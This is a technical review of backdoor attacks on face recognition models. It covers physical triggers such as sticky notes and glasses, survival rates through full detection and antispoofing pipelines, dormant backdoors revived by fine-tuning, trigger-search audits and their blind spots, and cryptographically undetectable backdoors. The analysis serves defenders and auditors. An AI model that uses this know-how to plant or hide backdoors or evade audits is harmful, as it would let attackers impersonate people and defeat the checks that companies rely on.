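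A good test would fine-tune a backdoored extractor and a clean one on the same photographs of new people, once training only the last layers and once training every layer. It would then set each extractor's threshold to give the same false match rate, enrol people who were not in the fine-tuning data, and try the trigger on both extractors.

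## Whether the attack works through a camera and a full recognition system

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning still has to work on images from a live camera. In most experiments so far, researchers pasted the trigger into an image file, always in the same place and at the same size, and gave the file directly to the recognition network. At a real door, the light changes the trigger's colours, and the attacker's pose changes its shape and position. The detection and alignment steps then crop, rotate and resize the image, which can cut off a trigger held beside the face. The antispoofing network may also reject the image, and a guard may notice the visitor holding a printed square beside their face.

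### How exact the trigger has to be

Researchers have studied wearable triggers since at least 2017, when Chen, Liu and colleagues used glasses in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Wenger, Passananti and colleagues used everyday objects worn on the face in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2021).

*Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) measured how far a trigger can differ from the one used in training and still work. The paper used a publicly available backdoored version of VGG-Face. Its makers had computed a square trigger from the clean model, then retrained the model to associate the square with one person, the attacker's target. When Pasquini and Böhme pasted the square into one photograph of each person the model was trained to recognise, it classified 89% of the photographs as the target. The rate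 was close to 100% on 1,000 photographs of other people.

They then moved, rotated, resized, recoloured and partly covered the square. Misplacing it and covering it weakened the attack most. Shrinking it hurt the attack much more than enlarging it, and covering the centre or the upper left corner hurt more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere. Sharpening made almost no difference, while higher contrast or a position closer to the middle of the picture helped the attack. The success rate stayed at or above 50% for every change too slight for a person to see, so the attacker doesn't need a perfect copy.

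Pasquini and Böhme printed the square trigger, mounted it on a rigid backing and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces at a webcam. It worked about as often as a digital trigger in the same position, although the classifier was generally less confident. A red frame on the screen showed the volunteers exactly where to hold the trigger, a guide an intruder would not have. The lower confidence did little to weaken the attack on a classifier, but it might matter in a system with a matching threshold.

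Success rates can overstate the effect of a trigger. The same study tested a second model, which estimates age, with a backdoor meant to classify anyone with the trigger as two or younger. Even with the trigger completely covered, the model gave that answer at least 40% of the time, because it was inaccurate to begin with and nearly all its mistakes fell in the attacker's chosen class.

Researchers have more recently looked for triggers that attract less attention. In *MakeupAttack*, Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier face triggers as simple and visible, and use makeup instead. A guard has little reason to question makeup or glasses.

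### The survival rate

Le Roux and colleagues ran the most thorough test of complete systems. They combined two face detectors, two antispoofing networks and five extractors to make 20 systems, and tried 15 attacks, with a backdoor in only one network at a time. They tested the systems on images from 256 people, 2,048 of live faces and 2,048 of spoofs, such as printed photographs and replayed videos.

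The trigger in most of the attacks was either a small patch of random pixels in the bottom right corner of the face or a faint pattern of waves across the whole face. The researchers added it to the original picture before face detection, so it went through cropping and alignment like the rest of the image.

They call the overall success of an attack its survival rate:

survival rate = detection × antispoofing acceptance × false match rate

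The first term is, roughly, the share of triggered faces that the detector finds. (Strictly, it is average precision, a standard score for detectors.) The second is the share of those faces that the antispoofing network accepts as live. The third is the false match rate for pairs of triggered faces that got through. If a detector finds 98% of triggered faces, the antispoofing network accepts 90% of those and the matcher wrongly accepts 80% of the remaining pairs, the survival rate is

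0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.71

The attacks are all-to-one, so they depend on an insider who enrols with the trigger. The formula counts detection and antispoofing only once, so it describes an outsider's attempt after the insider has enrolled. If the insider also had to get through on a single try, and the two attempts were independent, the chance of both succeeding in the example would be (0.98 × 0.90)² × 0.80, or about 62%. The chance would be higher if the insider could retry.

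### Which network is the best target

Every type of network was easy to backdoor when tested separately. Triggers fooled the detectors up to 99.6% of the time, and the antispoofing networks accepted at least 99.9% of triggered spoofs as live. All-to-one backdoors, trained into the extractors with mislabelled images, made them match different people almost every time, but master faces succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

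The detector can cause a false match in two ways. In a landmark shift attack, the trigger makes the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth, so the alignment step warps the face. The extractor has never processed faces warped like this, and it gives many of them similar embeddings. In a face generation attack, the trigger makes the detector report a face where there is only a pattern. The extractor then computes an embedding of the pattern, which matches the embedding of anyone else who shows the same pattern.

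The table gives survival rates for two systems that differ only in the antispoofing network. Both use the MobileNetV1 detector and the MobileFaceNet extractor.

| Network with the backdoor | Attack | With AENet antispoofing | With MobileNetV2 antispoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Landmark shift, waves | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector | Face generation, waves | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector | Face generation, half-transparent patch | 58.1% | 27.6% |
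| Antispoofing | Waves | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Antispoofing | Glasses | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Extractor | Waves | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Extractor | Patch | 19.8% | 20.8% |

An attacker who can choose which network to backdoor might therefore do better with the detector or the antispoofing network than with the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a backdoor in any one network is enough to compromise the system.

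The choice of antispoofing network can still determine whether the attack works. The landmark shift attack had the highest survival rate in the table with AENet, which accepted 97.6% of the warped faces. MobileNetV2 accepted only 1.6% of them, and with that network and the same detector, the attack's survival rate was 1.0% or lower with all five extractors. An attacker who supplies only the detector has no control over which antispoofing network the system uses.

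The antispoofing check also explains the poor result for a patch in the extractor. AENet accepted 96.0% of ordinary live faces but only 20.5% of those with the patch, although it wasn't designed to detect triggers. The patched faces that it accepted matched 97.8% of the time.

Some systems also include a network that rejects poor-quality images. In a preliminary test, one such network offered limited protection, letting through 90.3% of faces with the patch and 70.2% of those with waves. The patch's overall survival rate was 51.3% in that test and 19.8% in the test without the quality check. An extra check can only lower the survival rate, so the tests must have differed in some other way, and the two rates can't be compared fairly.

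### What the trigger does to a clean extractor

A survival rate does not prove that the backdoor caused the match, because the waves cover the whole face and could make different people look alike even to a clean extractor. Le Roux and colleagues do not compare backdoored extractors with clean ones, but their tables contain the numbers needed to do so, since the extractor is clean in every test of a backdoored antispoofing network. The next table shows how often the matcher accepted two different people as the same person in systems with the MobileNetV1 detector and AENet.

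| Extractor | Clean extractor, no trigger | Clean extractor, waves | Backdoored extractor, waves | Clean extractor, patch | Backdoored extractor, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 0.7% | 21.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 95.6% |
| ResNet50 | 1.8% | 64.7% | 95.6% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| MobileFaceNet | 3.7% | 89.6% | 95.3% | 2.9% | 97.8% |
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 4.4% | 66.6% | 96.1% | 4.6% | 97.5% |
| RobFaceNet | 14.0% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 11.5% | 97.9% |

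The comparison is rough because the triggered images were spoofs for the clean extractors and live faces for the backdoored ones, but the difference between the triggers is large enough to be clear anyway. The patch has no effect on a clean extractor, so the backdoor causes almost all of the patch's matches. The waves fool a clean MobileFaceNet nearly as well as a backdoored one, and with RobFaceNet the backdoor adds almost nothing. The 71.3% survival rate for waves in MobileFaceNet therefore mostly reflects the trigger itself. The 19.8% rate for the patch is a better estimate of what the extractor's backdoor contributes in that system.

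The extractors also wrongly matched too many pairs without any trigger, as the first column of figures shows. (The paper labels these figures as false rejections, but they must be false matches, because one broken extractor that matched everybody has 99.6%.) Even the strictest of these extractors wrongly matched 0.7% of pairs, which is 70 times the one in 10,000 that NIST allows. RobFaceNet's rate was 1,400 times the limit. A stricter threshold can't add any matches, so survival rates would be the same or lower in a system that met NIST's requirement. The patch has a good chance of still working in such a system, because it worked almost as well with IRSE50 as with the looser extractors. The waves dropped to 48.0% with IRSE50.

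An attacker may not need a malicious model. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes an attack called FIBA, in which the attacker computes a pattern, adds it to a face and enrols that face. Anyone who later shows the same pattern can match the record. When Le Roux and colleagues tried the pattern on systems with no backdoor, it survived 23.6% of the time with AENet and MobileFaceNet. Training a backdoor into the extractor with one of these patterns as its trigger gave a survival rate of 19.7%. FIBA's pattern is larger and more conspicuous than the patch, but an insider willing to enrol with it on their face needs no help from the supplier.

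Chen, Shen and colleagues also argue that attacks that require changing the training data are "far from feasible", because an attacker usually doesn't know which system the victim uses and has no authority over its training data. This objection is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider trying to get into one particular building. It is weaker if the attacker supplies the model, because a supplier controls the training and can wait to see which companies download the model.

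### A backdoor in the antispoofing check

An attacker who fools the antispoofing network can hold up a photograph or play a video, which makes some triggers much more practical. A pattern of fine waves across the whole face, for example, is hard to wear, but the attacker can easily print a photograph that already contains it.

In 2025, Le Roux and colleagues trained antispoofing backdoors with four triggers and two networks. The backdoors worked almost perfectly in isolation, but some did much worse in a complete system. With AENet, the share of triggered spoofs accepted as live in the complete system was 97.7% for waves, 86.6% for glasses, 43.3% for the patch and 7.0% for a computed pattern. The computed pattern probably did worst because alignment damaged it.

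The survival rate may understate the danger, because it counts only matches between different people who share a trigger. An attacker could instead add the patch to a photograph of a real employee, which the extractor could correctly match to that employee. This attacker needs no insider and can choose the victim after the company has installed the system. The patch in AENet scored only 1.2% on the all-to-one measure, because it did not make strangers match each other. But AENet accepted 43.3% of photographs and videos with the patch as live, compared with 18.8% without it, and the backdoored MobileNetV2 accepted about 74%, compared with 15%. Le Roux and colleagues did not measure how often a patched photograph would match the person it shows, but the rate could well be high, since the patch covers only a corner of the face.

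These networks simply classify each input as live or spoof. Le Roux and colleagues call this a main limitation of their study, because industry uses more advanced methods and private data that they could not obtain. For instance, a phone that measures depth might reject a flat photograph whatever pattern is on it.

### Trials with paper and a sticky note

Le Roux and colleagues also tried some of the attacks with a webcam. For the detector backdoors, they printed the triggers on white paper. The face generation attack survived more than 95% of the time when the insider and the attacker used the same pattern. The landmark shift attack, which was the best detector attack on image files, was less reliable on camera. The landmarks flickered between their correct and shifted positions, and the researchers did not calculate a rate for it.

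To test an extractor, they used a beige sticky note as the trigger. They photographed the note 20 times at different angles, cropped the pictures and added varied versions of them to the training images, so that the backdoor would not depend on one view. The backdoor worked every time on image files. They then photographed ten people with the note nine times over two days, and ran the pictures through a complete system with a clean detector and a clean AENet.

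The survival rate was about 70% between pictures taken on the same day and about 20% between pictures from different days. The researchers attribute the drop to changed conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to a break-in, since an insider would normally enrol well before the outsider arrives. Repeated attempts would help the attacker. If each had an independent 20% chance, at least one of five would succeed about 67% of the time, but attempts made a minute apart in the same lighting are unlikely to be independent.

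The trigger also failed when a hand covered two or more of the note's sides, when someone drew over it, or when squeezing the note made the light on it uneven. It seems to need clean edges and a large beige area.

The attack still did better than the digital tests would suggest. The survival rate is a product of rates that are each at most 1, so a survival rate of 70% means that AENet accepted at least 70% of the faces with a sticky note, compared with 20.5% of the faces with a digital patch. An antispoofing network may be less likely to reject a picture with a real object in the scene than one with pixels stamped onto it. However, the test used only ten people and one webcam, and Le Roux and colleagues give no figure for the same note with a clean extractor.

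### What poisoned training data can show about pretrained models

In nearly all these attacks, the backdoor entered through poisoned training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues used data poisoning in 2017. Le Roux and colleagues trained their detectors and antispoofing networks on poisoned images, and backdoored clean extractors by training them further on poisoned faces. *Trembling triggers* came closest to using a malicious pretrained model, because it retrained a downloaded clean network with the trigger. FIBA is an exception, since it changes neither the model nor its training data. No one in these camera and full-system tests fine-tuned the backdoored network on clean faces afterwards.

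These experiments are still good evidence about cameras, because the response to a trigger depends on the weights in the working system, and a supplier could release exactly the weights that Le Roux and colleagues produced. A supplier can also do more than someone who can only slip images into a dataset, because the supplier controls the rest of the training. Le Roux and colleagues found that backdoored identities are usually the quickest for an extractor to learn, so they removed the ten fastest-learned identities early in training. This stopped the backdoor in all five extractors without a noticeable loss of accuracy. But only whoever trains the extractor can do this, and a malicious supplier would not.

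The results are much less informative about an extractor that the company has fine-tuned. In the system with AENet and MobileFaceNet, waves in the extractor had a survival rate of 71.3%. If clean training reduced the share of false matches from 95.3% to a hypothetical 40% and changed nothing else, the survival rate would fall to 30%. Fine-tuning might also leave a response that still works on a clean image file but not in poor light. Researchers therefore can't safely measure persistence on files and camera performance on a fresh backdoor, then multiply the two.

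One result hints that training on clean images could weaken a backdoor. The extractor learned the patch backdoor when 0.05% of the training images carried it, but not when 0.01% did. At the lower rate, only about one batch in ten contained a poisoned image, and Le Roux and colleagues think the extractor forgot too much between those batches. But that backdoor never became established, and a well-established one may be harder to erase.

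The findings apply more directly to a detector or antispoofing network that a company uses as supplied. A company that fine-tunes its extractor on staff photographs has no obvious reason to retrain the detector, which only has to find faces. A backdoor in the detector would therefore not have to survive fine-tuning.

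## What an audit of a pretrained model can find

A company that downloads a face model usually doesn't know whether it contains a backdoor or what the trigger would look like. An auditor tries to find out before the model is used, and the chance of success depends on what the auditor can obtain.

| Access | What the auditor can do with it | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit images and record the names, embeddings or match decisions | A commercial face recognition service |
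| Weights | Examine the layers and compute which changes to an image would alter the output | A model from a public site |
| Training data | Look for altered or mislabelled images | A supplier that opens its records |
| A trusted reference model | Give both models the same images and compare the results | A company with a second extractor from an unrelated supplier |

In a "black-box" audit, the auditor sees only the model's outputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) uses "white-box" for an auditor who also has the weights and the training data, and who can therefore run every black-box test. Most companies that download a face model are between the two, because they get the weights but not the training data.

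Timing matters too, because an auditor who tests only the released model may miss a dormant backdoor.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An accuracy test measures how often a model is right on photographs like those the company expects. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has set aside, but this won't show what the classifier does with rare inputs. The supplier can sell customers a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval.

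Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one photograph in a million. A test with 10,000 photographs has a 99% chance of containing no trigger, and if one did turn up, the single error would go unnoticed among the ordinary ones. An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger.

A drop in accuracy can still hint at a clumsy attack. The latent backdoor in VGG-Face made the downstream classifier clearly less accurate, but an auditor needs a clean model to compare against to notice the drop. Some attacks, such as the weight edits that merge two people's identities, barely reduce accuracy.

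### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion is a search for the smallest change to an image that makes a model produce a particular output. The best-known version is from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). *Neural Cleanse* gives the example of a model that identifies any face with a certain symbol on it as Bill Gates. Making a clean model identify photographs of many different people as Bill Gates should require changing a large part of each picture, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor.

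The auditor needs the weights and some clean photographs, but no examples of the trigger. The search has four steps:

1. Pick one of the model's labels, *t*.
2. Look for a pattern *Δ* and a mask *m*, which sets where and how strongly the pattern covers the image, that together turn clean photographs of anyone into *t*.
3. Repeat the search for every other label.
4. Compare the sizes of the masks and look for one that is unusually small.

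In the second step, the auditor adjusts *m* and *Δ* to make this sum as small as possible, averaged over the clean photographs *x*:

error(*f*((1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *Δ*), *t*) + *λ* · size(*m*)

The error is small when the model *f* assigns the altered photograph to *t*. The second term penalises large masks, and *λ* sets the balance between the two terms.

For the comparison, the auditor uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the mask sizes from their own median. Take a classifier for five people whose masks cover 20, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. (These sizes are invented.) The median is 95 and the MAD is 5. The score for each label is

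(median − size) / MAD

which comes to 15 for the mask of 20 pixels and only 1 for the mask of 90. The auditor would suspect a backdoor aimed at the person with the smallest mask. An ordinary average would work less well here, because the suspicious label would pull it towards itself.

The method assumes that the trigger is small and that few labels have one. If an attacker planted backdoors for most labels, small masks would be normal and none would stand out. A trigger made of faint waves across the whole face has no small mask to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that such searches also miss triggers that are not fixed patterns, such as a change in the style of the image. The method also needs one search per label, so VGG-Face, with 2,622 people, needs 2,622 searches.

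### A model without the victim's label

A more basic problem is that Neural Cleanse searches the labels in the pretrained model, and a latent backdoor can target someone who has no label there, such as a company's director. An auditor can correctly conclude that no label has a planted trigger, even though a trigger already produces the director's features at an internal layer.

An auditor can run the search once the company builds its own classifier, because the director then has a label. An open-set extractor never has labels. An auditor could instead use the enrolled embeddings and look for the smallest patch that brings everyone's embedding close enough to the director's to count as a match. That would take one search per enrolled person and another whenever someone joins. It would not find an all-to-one backdoor until the dishonest insider had enrolled. It could also miss a one-to-one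 backdoor if the trigger works only on the attacker's face, because the search looks for a patch that works on everyone.

DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), needs no labels. The auditor looks for a patch that makes the embeddings of different images almost identical, without choosing a target embedding in advance. The version that Jin and colleagues used searches for the smallest patch that gives the embeddings of the patched images an average cosine similarity of 0.99. It flags the encoder if that patch covers less than 10% of the image.

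DECREE is suited to finding an all-to-one backdoor in a face extractor, which maps any face with the trigger to one region. It might also catch a latent backdoor, because that trigger covered 4% of the image and pushed every face towards the same output at layer 14. The original latent backdoor experiments did not test this, because DECREE came four years later. DECREE would probably miss a merger of two identities, because the merger uses no patch and affects only two people.

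### Training a detector on other models

An auditor can also train a classifier to recognize backdoored models. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), from Xu, Wang and colleagues in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2021), does this and needs only the suspect model's outputs. The auditor trains many practice models, some clean and some with a variety of backdoors, and records their outputs on the same set of images. The classifier learns from these outputs to tell which models have a backdoor. Its training also adjusts the images to make the difference clearer.

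MNTD does not require the trigger to be small, but it relies on practice models that resemble the suspect one. Training them for a face extractor would take a lot of computation. Unnervik trained 240 backdoored networks to test one trigger on 16 people, and an auditor would also need clean networks and networks with other kinds of backdoor.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded the TrojAI programme to develop detectors, and NIST tested them without telling the research teams which models had backdoors. These tests allow a fair comparison of detectors, but only against the attacks the organisers chose. The first rounds used classifiers of artificial traffic signs, so their results are poor evidence of how well the detectors would work on face extractors.

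### Tests against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tried Neural Cleanse and DECREE on their Poison-then-Hide attack, which hides a backdoor that clean fine-tuning revives. The models were ResNet-50 networks that sort aerial photographs.

| Detector | Clean models flagged | Released models flagged | Fine-tuned models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DECREE | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

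The one success was probably luck, because the attacker's class, "parking lot", was not among the five classes that Neural Cleanse ranked as most suspicious in that model.

Dormancy can explain the failures on the released models but not those on the fine-tuned ones, where the trigger usually worked. A more likely reason is that the trigger changes pixels very slightly over the whole image, while both detectors look for a compact patch. The pattern that DECREE recovered did not resemble the real trigger. Five models are also a small sample. A detector that catches 45% of such models would still miss all five about one time in twenty.

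CLIP-Inspector did much better. Jindal, Anand and colleagues designed it in 2026 for developers who adapt CLIP, the encoder trained on images paired with text, by tuning its text prompts. It reconstructs a trigger with images from outside the model's intended task, then uses that trigger to repair the model. Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully fine-tuned models and report that it flagged all five of their backdoored CLIP models. After the repair, the real trigger produced the attacker's class 2.15% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with 45 classes, and accuracy on clean images was 95.07%.

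This is good evidence that an auditor can find a dormant backdoor. It is weaker evidence of a general solution, because the method works only on CLIP and the result includes no false-alarm rate on clean CLIP models. Someone would have to redesign the method for a face extractor, which has no text encoder.

Jin and colleagues also tested DeDe, which screens each image as it arrives instead of auditing the model. It tries to reconstruct the image from its embedding and rejects the image if the reconstruction is poor. With ResNet-50 it accepted only 21% of clean images, so a door with this filter would turn away about four employees in five. The trigger still worked on 96% of the triggered images that got through.

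### Methods for face recognition

Most detectors look for patches that nobody could wear unnoticed, but Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, look for sunglasses, hats, bow ties, masks and false moustaches. They compute a raw pattern for each label, much as Neural Cleanse does, and compare it with pictures of real accessories to find the position and size at which each accessory best fits the pattern. They then paste the accessory onto clean photographs and measure how often the model outputs that label.

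The researchers trained 50 classifiers on faces from YouTube, each with a backdoor for a different accessory. The search used 50 accessories of the same kinds but not the same items, such as a different pair of red sunglasses. The right kind and colour of accessory was among the top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying every accessory in many positions. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the search, these figures fell to 68% and 38%.

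Backdoors that needed two accessories at once were harder to identify. The search put the right pair in its top five only 20% of the time, but the pairs it found fooled the classifier in 88.55% of attempts on average. An auditor can therefore discover that a classifier has a problem without finding the attacker's exact accessories.

Testing whether a classifier has a backdoor at all was less successful. Raj and colleagues tested ten clean and ten backdoored networks, and flagged a network if some accessory fooled it more than 80% of the time. They report that this flagged 94% of the backdoored networks and half of the clean ones. (With only ten backdoored networks, the 94% is presumably an average over several runs.) If one supplier in 1,000 were malicious, a positive result would raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to only about 0.19%.

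The researchers suggest that the false alarms reveal unintended backdoors. A hat that lets most people pass as one employee is dangerous whether or not someone planned it, but a company can learn little from the alarm about whether its supplier is honest. The method also checks each output label in turn, so it applies to classifiers but not directly to extractors.

Unnervik and colleagues designed their 2024 method, *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, for extractors. It uses a second face model as a reference. Two independently trained extractors give the same face quite different numbers, so the embeddings can't be compared directly. The auditor therefore gives both models the same clean faces and learns a matrix *W* that translates one set of embeddings into the other. For a new image *x*, the score is

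similarity(*W* · *e*(*x*), *r*(*x*))

where *e* is the suspect extractor and *r* is the reference. In the example with the two actors, the suspect model places Bruce Lee with the checkerboard close to Rowan Atkinson, while the reference still places him close to Bruce Lee. After translation the two embeddings disagree, and the score is low.

The two models can have different architectures and training data. According to Unnervik and colleagues, the comparison can work even when both contain a backdoor, which makes sense if the backdoors respond to different triggers. Its main limitation is that the models must be shown the trigger. With clean faces alone, the two extractors agree and the suspect model passes. The method is therefore better suited to checking faces at the door, where the attacker supplies the trigger, than to approving a model beforehand. The company has to run two extractors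 for every visitor, and a compromised detector or antispoofing network could cause both to give wrong results.

An auditor with the weights can also check for the edits of Zehavi and colleagues by counting the embedding's independent directions. Deleting one direction from a 512-number embedding leaves only 511. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that Zehavi and colleagues considered tests of this kind and showed how to evade them. An auditor should still run the count, because it takes very little computation and catches attackers who haven't disguised the edit.

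### Backdoors that no efficient audit can detect

All these detectors look for traces that particular attacks leave. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a supplier could plant a backdoor that leaves none. They compare models from an honest training procedure with models from a malicious version of it, and call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes any audit a company could carry out. Their proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept but have not proved.

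A supplier can backdoor any classifier so that an auditor who sees only its outputs can't feasibly detect the change. The method uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The supplier adds a small network that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added network overrides the classifier and gives the answer the attacker wants. To find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, the auditor would have to forge a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help with the forgery, but it might reveal the added network, which isn't disguised.

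A digital signature is an awkward trigger for a face camera because its digits must be exact, while the camera adds noise and the alignment step resizes the picture. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes would let the signature tolerate some disturbance.

Their white-box results are stronger but cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ of the second. The classifier chooses between two answers according to the sign of

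*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁ · *x* + *b*₁)) + *w*₂ cos(2π(*g*₂ · *x* + *b*₂)) + …

where each *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers and each *b*ᵢ is a random shift. The malicious supplier trains the model honestly on the right data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret built into it. Adding the secret key to any input shifts the value in every bracket by about one half, apart from whole numbers, which make no difference. Since

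cos(2π(*v* + ½)) = −cos(2π*v*)

every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling these numbers from honest random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, on which modern encryption also relies. A similar proof covers simple networks with one hidden layer.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the Fourier construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the attacker's, so the key gives its owner no real advantage. Neither white-box proof covers face extractors, which are deep networks with trained early layers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the approach with obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this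 far from practical, and even the honest models would have to contain obfuscated parts.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent can no longer change its weights. A backdoor in that network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning, but a developer who tried to fine-tune it would notice that the weights had not changed.

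### Newer proofs and what they require

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that the 2022 work left open whether general models can have backdoors that an auditor with the weights cannot detect. Several groups worked on this question in 2026.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some deep networks can hide a backdoor even from an auditor with unlimited computing power. The attacker knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input while the output stays almost the same. The proof requires whole-number inputs, a first layer that is a fixed random matrix compressing *n* inputs into *m* numbers, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the auditor's advantage over guessing is at most √(*m*/*n*), which is small when *m* is much smaller than *n*.

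The proof doesn't show how to make a stranger match the director, even though a false face match also involves two different inputs with nearly the same output. In the proof, the attacker can't choose both inputs, because the second is always the first plus the secret pattern. An ordinary face extractor also begins with trained layers rather than a fixed random matrix.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, study models closer to those developers download. They add a faint signal to the fully connected layers at the end of a pretrained image classifier and cover it with random noise. Finding the signal is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether random points are spread slightly more widely along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

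The trigger worked at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of objects and animals. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That corresponds to being right about 56% of the time. The backdoored classifiers lost 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy.

The proof assumes an auditor who has only the suspect weights, and compares the backdoored model with the original plus harmless noise. A company that also has the honest supplier's original file can immediately see that someone changed the model. The guarantee applies as the network's layers grow wider, and gives no exact figure for a network of a particular size. For transfer learning, the backdoor's location matters most. The attack leaves the feature encoder untouched, so a developer who replaces the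 classifier's last layers removes at least part of the backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced the attack's success, though not consistently.

These proofs rule out a universal efficient detector, but none of them covers a face extractor that a company has fine-tuned, and none shows that the backdoors in earlier experiments are undetectable. If an audit finds a backdoor, the company has a reason to reject the model, but a model that passes could still have one.

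### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If detection can fail in principle, a defender might try to neutralise any backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand washing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds two numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, and is wrong for 15% of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, runs the program to get *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then runs it again to add the two results, so that *u* cancels out. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who has corrupted the answer for one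 particular pair gains almost nothing, because the user hardly ever enters that pair.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers closely follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain simple logical rules such as short decision trees. The methods require no assumption about the suspect model beyond its measured accuracy, but the task must have the right structure. Face recognition has no known equivalent of the random number that cancels out, so nobody knows how to replace a question about one face with questions about random other faces.

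Another option, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can neutralise a backdoor if the trigger changes the image much less than the noise does. Sunglasses or a sticky note change it a lot, and enough noise to hide them would probably make the face hard to recognise too. The 2024 paper adds that a malicious supplier can corrupt the model's answers for all the images close to a chosen one, so that it gets the noisy copies wrong as well.

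### Where the weights came from

A company can also examine the model's history. The simplest tool is a digital signature, which the supplier computes from the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can then check that they are the ones the supplier released. This protects against an outsider altering an honest supplier's model in transit, but not against a dishonest supplier, who can sign a backdoored model. A face model converted to another file format no longer matches the original signature, so whoever converted it has to sign the new file.

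Training records list the data, software and steps that produced a model. They can help an investigator trace a poisoned dataset, but a malicious supplier can falsify them, and checking them requires repeating the training.

Independent retraining is the most convincing check but the least practical. The company downloaded a model because it lacked the computing power and the millions of photographs needed to train one. If the supplier's data contained poisoned images, retraining on that data would reproduce the backdoor. If the company did manage to train a clean model, it could use that model instead of the supplier's.

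A supplier could use a cryptographic proof of training to show that it ran an agreed procedure on agreed data, and the company could check the proof without repeating the training. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because their Fourier backdoor changes only those numbers. The company could supply the numbers itself, or several independent servers could generate them together. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. These proofs suit a supplier who provides only computing power, whereas a face recognition company usually relies on its supplier to choose the data and method.

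Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their own backdoor to prove where a model came from. Only the supplier that trained the model knows the secret pattern, so it can prove its identity by revealing the pattern. An auditor can check the claim with two queries, though the proof would not show that the supplier was honest.

### OWASP's five measures

OWASP's entry on transfer-learning attacks recommends five protective measures. Few of them affect a backdoor that is already in the weights.

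The first is to monitor and update the training data regularly. For a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model, that data is its own photographs, which are already clean in a transfer-learning attack. Further fine-tuning on new data can weaken some backdoors, but if the backdoor is dormant, clean training activates it.

OWASP also advises using secure and trusted training data. This would prevent the attack if an honest supplier applied it to its own data. But the company seldom controls the supplier's data, and fine-tuning on trustworthy photographs of its own staff does not remove an attack already in the pretrained model.

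Model isolation means keeping models and environments apart, for example by separating training from deployment. It can stop an intruder in one environment from reaching the other, but the backdoor still reaches the working system because the company itself copies the weights there.

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a model, usually by adding noise during training. If an honest supplier trains with it, an attacker might find it harder to plant a backdoor with a few poisoned photographs. If the company uses it for fine-tuning, it limits the influence of the company's own photographs. The added noise might disturb a backdoor, but the method doesn't guarantee this and tends to reduce accuracy.

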